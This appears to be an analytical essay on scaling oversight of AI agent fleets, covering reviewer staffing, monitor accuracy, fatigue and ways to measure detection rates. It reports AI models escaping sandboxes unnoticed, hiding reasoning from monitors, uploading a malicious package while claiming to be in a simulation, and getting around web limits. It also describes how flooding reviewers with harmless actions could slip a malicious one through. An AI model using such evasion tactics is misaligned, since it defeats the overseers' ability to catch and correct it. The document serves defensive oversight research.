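OpenAI said in March 2026 that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misaligned behaviour. Over five months, this covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. The unmonitored 0.1% amounts to tens of thousands of sessions and comes mainly from custom and local setups, where unusual behaviour may be more likely.

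A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If each takes half an hour to review, one person could handle them all. With 100 times the traffic and the same alert rate, reviewing about 670 alerts a day would take about 42 people working eight-hour days.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compare OpenAI and Anthropic in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They calculate that OpenAI's monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Even if each of the 50 reviews took an hour, the work would fill little more than one full-time job, or roughly one reviewer for every 24,000 agents. IXO, by contrast, described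 one person for every ten agents as current practice.

The low number may be reasonable, because automated filters and AI summaries select the 50 transcripts, so people presumably see the cases that look most serious. But the system depends on those filters. If people read 50 flags chosen at random, a problem would have to account for about 6% of all flags to have a 95% chance of appearing among them. For a problem in 1 flag in 1,000, the same chance would require about 3,000 reviews, or more than a year at the present pace. A filter can find problems it recognises much more reliably than random selection would, but it can do worse than random selection on problems it doesn't recognise.

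Both companies deserve some credit for publishing these numbers, since most companies that deploy agents publish nothing comparable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats agent oversight as one of three things the public should be able to track.

### False alarms

When incidents are rare, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Zhang and colleagues measured their 78% detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a monitor with those rates checked a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, it would raise 78 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so 1 alert in 129 would be correct. If each alert took a person 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours.

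If a second check cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05% without losing any correct alerts, there would be about 500 false alarms, and roughly 1 alert in 7 would be correct. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use, down from 0.38% for the original system. Reducing false alarms can therefore help human review more than any plausible amount of hiring. A company that cuts its false-alarm rate by 90% can run ten times as many sessions with about the same number of false alarms.

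AI can also help people deal with each alert, but only if it reduces the total time they spend. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that this total must include the extra work caused by AI errors that get past review. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to examine an alert, or 5 minutes to read an AI summary of it. If one summary in ten is wrong and each mistake takes two hours to repair, repairs add an average of 12 minutes per alert. The average time with summaries is then 17 minutes, 2 minutes longer than without them.

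### How many reviewers to hire

If a company gets 100 alerts an hour and each takes 15 minutes to review, 25 reviewers will be busy on average. The company needs more than 25 because alerts don't arrive evenly. *SARC* (2026) applies a standard queueing model, Erlang C, to the people who answer agents' requests for approval. In this model, the expected wait grows without limit if the work arriving equals or exceeds what the staff can do.

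The usual rule of thumb is square-root staffing:

reviewers = R + k × √R

The company needs about R + k√R reviewers, where R is the average number of busy reviewers and k reflects how much spare capacity the company wants. The formula uses a square root because, when alerts arrive independently, the number of reviewers needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about √R. With k = 1, a company with R = 25 needs 30 reviewers. If alerts increase a hundredfold, R rises to 2,500 and the company needs 2,550 reviewers, whereas increasing staff in proportion to alerts would give it 3,000.

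In the Erlang C model, roughly a quarter of alerts have to wait in both cases. Those alerts wait an average of 3 minutes with the small team and 18 seconds with the large one. So the larger team responds faster with proportionally less spare capacity.

The number of reviewers needed grows only slightly more slowly than the number of alerts. A hundredfold increase in alerts still requires 85 times as many reviewers, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.96. Human review will not become much more efficient at scale unless the alert rate falls.

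#### Bursts of alerts

The large team's efficiency makes it fragile. It has 2% more reviewers than its average load requires, so a 3% rise in alerts would make the queue grow indefinitely. The small team could absorb any rise below 20%.

Suppose alerts rise by 10% for eight hours. The small team then has enough work for 27.5 reviewers, which its 30 can handle. The large team has enough work for 2,750 reviewers but only has 2,550, and this shortfall of 200 creates a backlog of 1,600 hours of work by the end of the eight hours. When alerts return to normal, the large team has only 50 spare reviewers, so clearing the backlog takes another 32 hours.

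Agents that share a model tend to fail together, so bursts are likely. If the average load itself varies by about 10% from day to day, the standard deviation at a load of 2,500 is about 255 instead of 50, and k = 1 requires about 2,755 reviewers. For the small team, the same variation adds only about one person. The spare capacity needed for this variation grows in proportion to the load, so the square-root saving mostly disappears at large loads.

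No company will keep enough reviewers for every possible burst of agent actions, so it needs a rule for what happens when they fall behind. *SARC* proposes refusing any action that nobody can review while it is still reversible. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the company must slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Under either rule, a shortage of reviewers reduces the agents' output but doesn't let unreviewed actions through.

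Reviews can come too late even when there are enough reviewers. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes this problem from a lack of capacity. A company might review every alert by the end of the day and still fail to stop an agent from deleting a database at noon.

#### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already run large fleets of autonomous systems with human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants answer questions when a vehicle requests help, but they don't watch the vehicles continuously. The vehicle can reject their advice.

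The ratio of 1 to 43 therefore depends on how often the cars ask. If they asked half as often, one assistant could serve about 86 cars. An assistant who waits for questions also won't catch a car that makes a mistake without asking, so this isn't a ratio of monitors to agents in the sense used so far. Comparisons with other companies are difficult. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated remote assistance at autonomous vehicle companies and found wide differences in safety practices and a lack of transparency about how the companies use these workers.

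### What happens when reviewers get tired

The staffing formula assumes that a reviewer is as good at the end of a shift as at the start. Srikumar and Nguyen report burnout among 71% of people who work in security operations centres, where analysts can face thousands of alerts a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and concludes that overseeing AI systems gradually weakens the skills needed to do it. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who seldom do a task themselves get worse at spotting mistakes in it.

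*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents. Some took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews don't show how common these shortcuts are. But experienced developers should be better at overseeing agents than most people who will have to do it.

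*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effect of fatigue on a human reviewer. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action until reliability reaches 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, chosen for their difficulty. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. The rate was lower even though the system itself wrongly approved some dangerous actions.

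In theory, more human review can therefore make a system less safe. Turan acknowledges that this follows from his assumption about fatigue, which he didn't measure in real reviewers. In his model, five fresh reviewers with 25 actions each would catch everything, so the result is a reason to avoid overloading reviewers, not to avoid adding more of them.

The simulation also suggests how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, an attacker who submits 50 harmless actions before a malicious one succeeds 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the attacker doesn't start to succeed until they submit about 100 harmless actions first. An agent trying to hide something could use the same method.

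Some experimental evidence supports sending people fewer cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on hidden misbehaviour by AI agents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, people given selected cases detected about 15% more of the misbehaviour than people who oversaw everything. The experiment used artificial tasks, so the gain in a real company might differ.

Reviewers also tend to accept what AI systems recommend. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers secretly instructed AI agents to favour a particular option. The people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time. If an AI system filters the alerts, summarises them and suggests a verdict, the person who signs off may add very little to the review.

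### Better monitors or more of them

The earlier formula for blocking can be extended to include harmful acts that monitors examine but fail to recognise. If q is coverage and d is the share they recognise, then:

incidents = attempts × (1 − q × d)

If q is 99.9%, as at OpenAI, and d is 80%, about 20% of attempts get through. Raising q to 100% would barely change that, but raising d to 90% would halve it. A company in this position should spend extra money on better monitors, or on giving its existing monitors more time with each session.

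Running the same monitor several times is one way to use more computing power. If each check misses 20% of harmful acts and the misses are independent, two checks miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. But a monitor built on one model is likely to have blind spots, which are harmful acts it never recognises. The table compares a monitor whose misses are independent with one that also misses 20% per check, but where half of those misses are due to a blind spot.

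| Number of checks | Missed, no blind spot | Missed, with a blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | almost none | 10.0% |

When a model has a blind spot, a second check with the same model helps, but further checks add almost nothing. Two different models that each miss 20% together miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated. Each additional check also adds false alarms. If any check can raise an alert, two unrelated checks with a 1% false-alarm rate each have a combined rate of almost 2%.

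Anthropic found a version of this benefit in its classifiers. The probe and the external classifier each detected things that the other missed. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified.

Self-assessment is less reliable for monitoring agents, though, because it depends on an agent that may have misbehaved to report its own behavior honestly. Zhang and colleagues used it to detect harmful requests from users, where the model is usually not the one at fault. Self-assessment uses few enough resources to be worth including, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone to catch an agent that is hiding something.

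Monitors may also need to improve when the agents do. Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* shows in a theoretical model that it is most efficient to pair the best supervisors with the best agents. The model assumes that agents respond to rewards and penalties, which is doubtful for real agents. The pairing is still sensible in practice, because a stronger agent can usually do more damage and may be harder for a weak monitor to follow.

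#### Checking the monitors

People can check monitors by sampling, as they can check agents. If they examine 3,000 random sessions in which the monitor raised no alert and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that it missed harm in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such sessions. The number of reviews required doesn't grow with the fleet.

This guarantee is weak at scale, however. If the company runs 10 million sessions, a miss rate just under 1 in 1,000 would allow almost 10,000 harmful ones. Reading only flagged sessions provides no guarantee, because it can't reveal what the monitor missed. The 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week were chosen because they were flagged, so they are useful for confirming incidents but not for measuring misses.

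### Agents that are harder to monitor

A company's monitoring can get worse while its budget stays the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how easily monitors can catch new models that misbehave. Many of the properties that make misbehaviour detectable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that companies typically use one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning.

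Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can plan more without leaving anything for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

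The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the models were following instructions, so these rates don't predict how often agents will escape in ordinary use.

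An attempt could also fail because the model couldn't get out, so 45% isn't the monitor's miss rate either. But the two effects have the same consequence for a company. If it expanded its fleet tenfold and switched to a model that escaped unnoticed three times as often per attempt, it would have 30 times as many unnoticed escapes, assuming the same number of attempts per agent. Ten times as many monitors of the same kind would keep coverage constant but wouldn't reduce the threefold increase in unnoticed escapes per attempt.

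Letting the monitor read the agents' reasoning would help as long as that reasoning remains informative. A stronger sandbox might be a better use of effort, because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

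## Testing whether the oversight is enough

A company that already runs agents can measure its own exponents and elasticities instead of relying on those from cities and police. The main difficulty is that the company sees only the incidents its monitors detect, and more monitoring detects more incidents.

Recorded incidents, like recorded crime, can rise while actual incidents fall, because the count depends on how many are detected. Suppose agents cause 200 incidents a year and monitors detect 20% of them, so the company records 40. The company then doubles its monitoring. Incidents fall by a quarter, to 150, but the monitors now detect 40% of them, so the number recorded rises by half, to 60.

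Anthropic's recorded count of incidents rose by a third although no agent had done anything new. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, as Fortune (2026) reports. In September, it disclosed a fourth, which dated from January and was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

The rate also depends on which sessions a company counts, and a useful rate includes only those in which the incident was possible. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. Four in the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched later is about 1 in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower. But about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so this kind of incident probably couldn't have happened in them.

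### Planting test incidents

A company can estimate the share of incidents its monitors detect by staging some itself. Engineers write harmless imitations of forbidden acts, such as copying a decoy customer database to an outside address that the company controls. They insert these into ordinary sessions at random times, without telling the reviewers, and count how many lead to a confirmed alert. Dividing the number of real incidents recorded by the share of staged ones detected gives an estimate of how many real incidents occurred.

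If the company plants 50 test incidents and catches 40, it detects 80%. If it also records 60 real incidents, that implies about 75 occurred. With only 50 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 67% to 89%, so the real total could be from 68 to 90. Planting 400 would narrow the interval to 76–84%. The number of tests needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the number of agents.

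The tests should include human review as well as the monitors. If monitors flag 90% of incidents but reviewers dismiss 20% of those correct flags, the company detects only 72% of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes people who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, the practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error.

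Planted incidents may be easier to detect than real ones. In Anthropic's tests on three of its known incidents, new live blocking monitors reliably caught them. But a set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. An engineer writing a short test might not think to include hours of misleading reasoning.

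Replaying real incidents avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of incident a company already knows about. The company should therefore treat the detection rate from planted tests as an upper limit on the rate for real incidents. It should also keep the tests out of any record that other agents read, since agents tend to copy cheating they see.

### Comparing two monitors

Two monitors that examine the same sessions independently can also reveal how many incidents both of them missed. Ecologists count animals this way and call the method capture-recapture. Suppose one monitor finds 40 incidents, another finds 50, and 20 of these are the same. The second monitor found half of the first one's 40, so it probably finds about half of all incidents. Since it found 50, there are about 100 in total:

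total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the monitors found 70 different incidents, so they missed about 30. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 75 to 120.

This estimate will be too low if the same incidents are easy for both monitors to catch. In the table, each monitor catches 80% of obvious incidents and 20% of subtle ones.

| Kind of incident | Real number | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total |
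| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Subtle | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All together | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

Estimating each kind of incident separately gives the right answer, while combining them into one estimate misses about a quarter of the incidents. Neither approach can reveal incidents that one of the monitors never recognises. It therefore helps to use monitors that work differently, such as one that reads the agents' reasoning and one that reads network logs.

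Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was a rough test of this kind. The company already knew of four incidents, and the search found the same four and no others as severe. The formula gives an estimated total of four, with none missed. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the search catches nearly everything. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it began, so the search wasn't fully independent.

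### How many sessions a test needs

These methods depend on counting incidents, but the most serious ones are rare. Suppose a company compares two equal groups of sessions, one with extra monitoring, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 47 incidents in the group with normal monitoring to detect a halving of the incident rate, and about 1,500 to detect a 10% reduction.

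| Incident rate | Sessions per group to detect a halving | Sessions per group to detect a 10% fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 15 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | 24 million | 750 million |

The last row is realistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports unauthorised data transfers in under 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or fewer than 1 in 500,000. If the rate were 1 in 500,000 sessions, a company with 1,000 agents each running 20 sessions a day would need more than six years to detect that it had halved. With 10,000 agents, the company would need about eight months.

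One way around this is to count something more common, such as blocked attempts, or to test agents in simulations that tempt them to misbehave. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. About 20 runs of each model are enough to detect a difference that large. However, like a benchmark, the simulation can rank models but can't predict the number of incidents per year.

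### Varying monitoring at random

A company can measure its own elasticity by dividing its agents into groups that don't communicate and doubling the monitoring for a randomly chosen half of the groups. Keeping the groups apart stops misbehaviour in one from spreading to another. Choosing at random means riskier agents are no more likely to get the extra monitoring, which avoids the reverse causality that made police look harmful in simple comparisons.

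The company also needs a separate audit that examines both halves equally closely, or the half with more monitors will appear to have more incidents. The audit can miss some incidents without biasing the result, as long as it misses the same share in each half. The company could check this by planting test incidents in both halves.

Suppose the audit finds 400 incidents in the half with normal monitoring and 300 in the other:

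e = −log(300/400) / log(2) = 0.42

If the incidents are independent, the 95% interval is 0.20 to 0.63. If they come in bursts that make the variance of the counts four times as large, the interval widens to −0.02 to 0.85, which is little better than the intervals from the police studies.

A company can also test far larger changes than any city has. Giving 5% of the groups ten times the usual monitoring raises total monitoring by only 45%. The result could show whether incidents level off or drop once monitoring passes a threshold. With so few groups, though, the company may need a long trial to collect enough incidents.

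If the monitors can block actions, the company should count attempted and completed incidents separately. A fall in attempts would suggest that agents behave differently when they are monitored more closely. If only completed incidents fall, the monitors are blocking misbehaviour without discouraging it.

### Growing in stages

To measure how incidents grow with numbers, a company can double its fleet, wait a month, and measure again before the next doubling. During each stage, it should keep the model, the tasks, the permissions and the total amount of monitoring the same. Suppose real incidents rise from 100 a month with 1,000 agents to 260 with 2,000:

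c = log(260/100) / log(2) = 1.38

The exponent has to be calculated from all incidents, including those the monitors miss. If a company doubles its agents without adding monitors, coverage halves, and detection might fall from 80% to 40%. The company might then record 80 incidents in the first month and 104 in the second, which gives an exponent of 0.38, and wrongly conclude that each agent behaves better in a larger fleet. Actual incidents would have risen from 100 to 260, or 30% more per agent.

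With a c of 1.38 and an e of 0.42, a company with ten times the agents needs about 8 times the monitors to keep the incident rate constant. But the 95% interval for c runs from 1.05 to 1.71, so the requirement could be anywhere from 1.3 to about 50 times, even if e is exactly right. For the next doubling of agents, the range is only 1.1 to 3.3 times, so a company should plan one doubling at a time and measure again after each.

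Incidents may also change during the month for reasons unrelated to fleet size. To account for this, the company can keep a separate group of agents at its original size for comparison.

### Signs that oversight has fallen behind

Trials like these take months, so a company also needs quicker warnings. A growing queue of unreviewed alerts is the most direct one. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to decide what to do about each one the systems flagged. Problems began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

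Tired reviewers can keep the queue short by dismissing alerts too quickly, so a short queue doesn't prove that the oversight is enough. The company can detect this by checking whether reviewers have started to dismiss more of the planted incidents.

Detecting problems later is another sign that oversight is not enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models that took unintended actions on real websites. Some exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and others reached data without the required fee or access token. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

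Police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The 81 days include the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it. The tip did little harm only because it ended up in the website's spam and never reached investigators.

The average delay in detecting incidents can mislead, because a better search also finds older incidents. When Anthropic found the January incident in August, its average delay rose even though its detection had improved. Planted incidents give a clearer measure, because the company can track how quickly it catches the same kind of incident from month to month.

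It is also a bad sign when outsiders find incidents before the company does. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the operator of a link-shortening service contacted Anthropic after Claude had used such services to get around limits on its web tool. A company can use outside reports to estimate its own detection rate. If outsiders report ten incidents and the company had already found six of them, it detects about 60% of the incidents outsiders notice.

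The October report isn't enough to judge whether Anthropic's oversight is keeping up. As Rijo points out, it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Anthropic was still searching a much larger set of transcripts and planned to report new cases as it found them. A longer list of cases in the next report could mean that the models behave worse or just that the search is more thorough.

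### When the company can't afford enough monitors

If a company needs more monitors than it can afford, it can cap the number of agents, limit their contact with each other, use a model that misbehaves less, or restrict what agents may do.

If a company caps its fleet, it loses the work that extra agents would have done. Suppose the monitors for 1,000 agents cost 5% of what the agents' work is worth. If monitors must grow as N^1.32, the city-based figure for a constant incident rate, each additional agent's work is worth more than the extra monitoring it requires until the fleet reaches almost 5 million agents. No one should trust the exponent at that scale, but the result suggests that a cap would rarely be necessary to keep the incident rate constant. If monitors must grow as N^3.32 to keep the total number of incidents constant, the company should stop adding agents at about 2,200.

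A temporary pause is less disruptive and gives the monitors time to catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken measures such as slowing releases or pausing some training, but that neither is stopping.

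Limiting contact between agents is cheap to set up, but they then can't reuse each other's work. If a fifth of their tasks repeat something another team has already done, the company pays for that fifth twice. Limiting contact also prevents only incidents in which agents influence one another. Each of the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September involved one agent working alone, so separating the agents wouldn't have prevented any of them.

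A better model improves every agent at once. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company would need about seven times as many monitors to match the improvement from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 in Anthropic's simulation. A company that buys its models may face a higher price or worse performance on some tasks when it switches. It also has to repeat its measurements, because the new model may be harder to monitor. Developers give up training time. Anthropic, for example, discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat.

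Taking a permission away from agents also stops the work that depends on it. If submitting web forms makes up 10% of the agents' work but causes 60% of their incidents, removing that permission prevents those incidents but loses a tenth of the work. Preventing as many incidents by adding monitors would take about six times the current number, again assuming an elasticity of 0.5.

Turning off internet access makes tests safer but limits what they can measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately left access on in 43 test runs of Mythos 5, and that in nine of them the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows access by default. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring is reliable.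 Until then, it can't use those evaluations to grade Claude on tasks that need live websites.

Restrictions also take engineering work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, the company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

A company also has to check that its restrictions are in force. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic now asks that, before every evaluation, its testing partners verify the isolation and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
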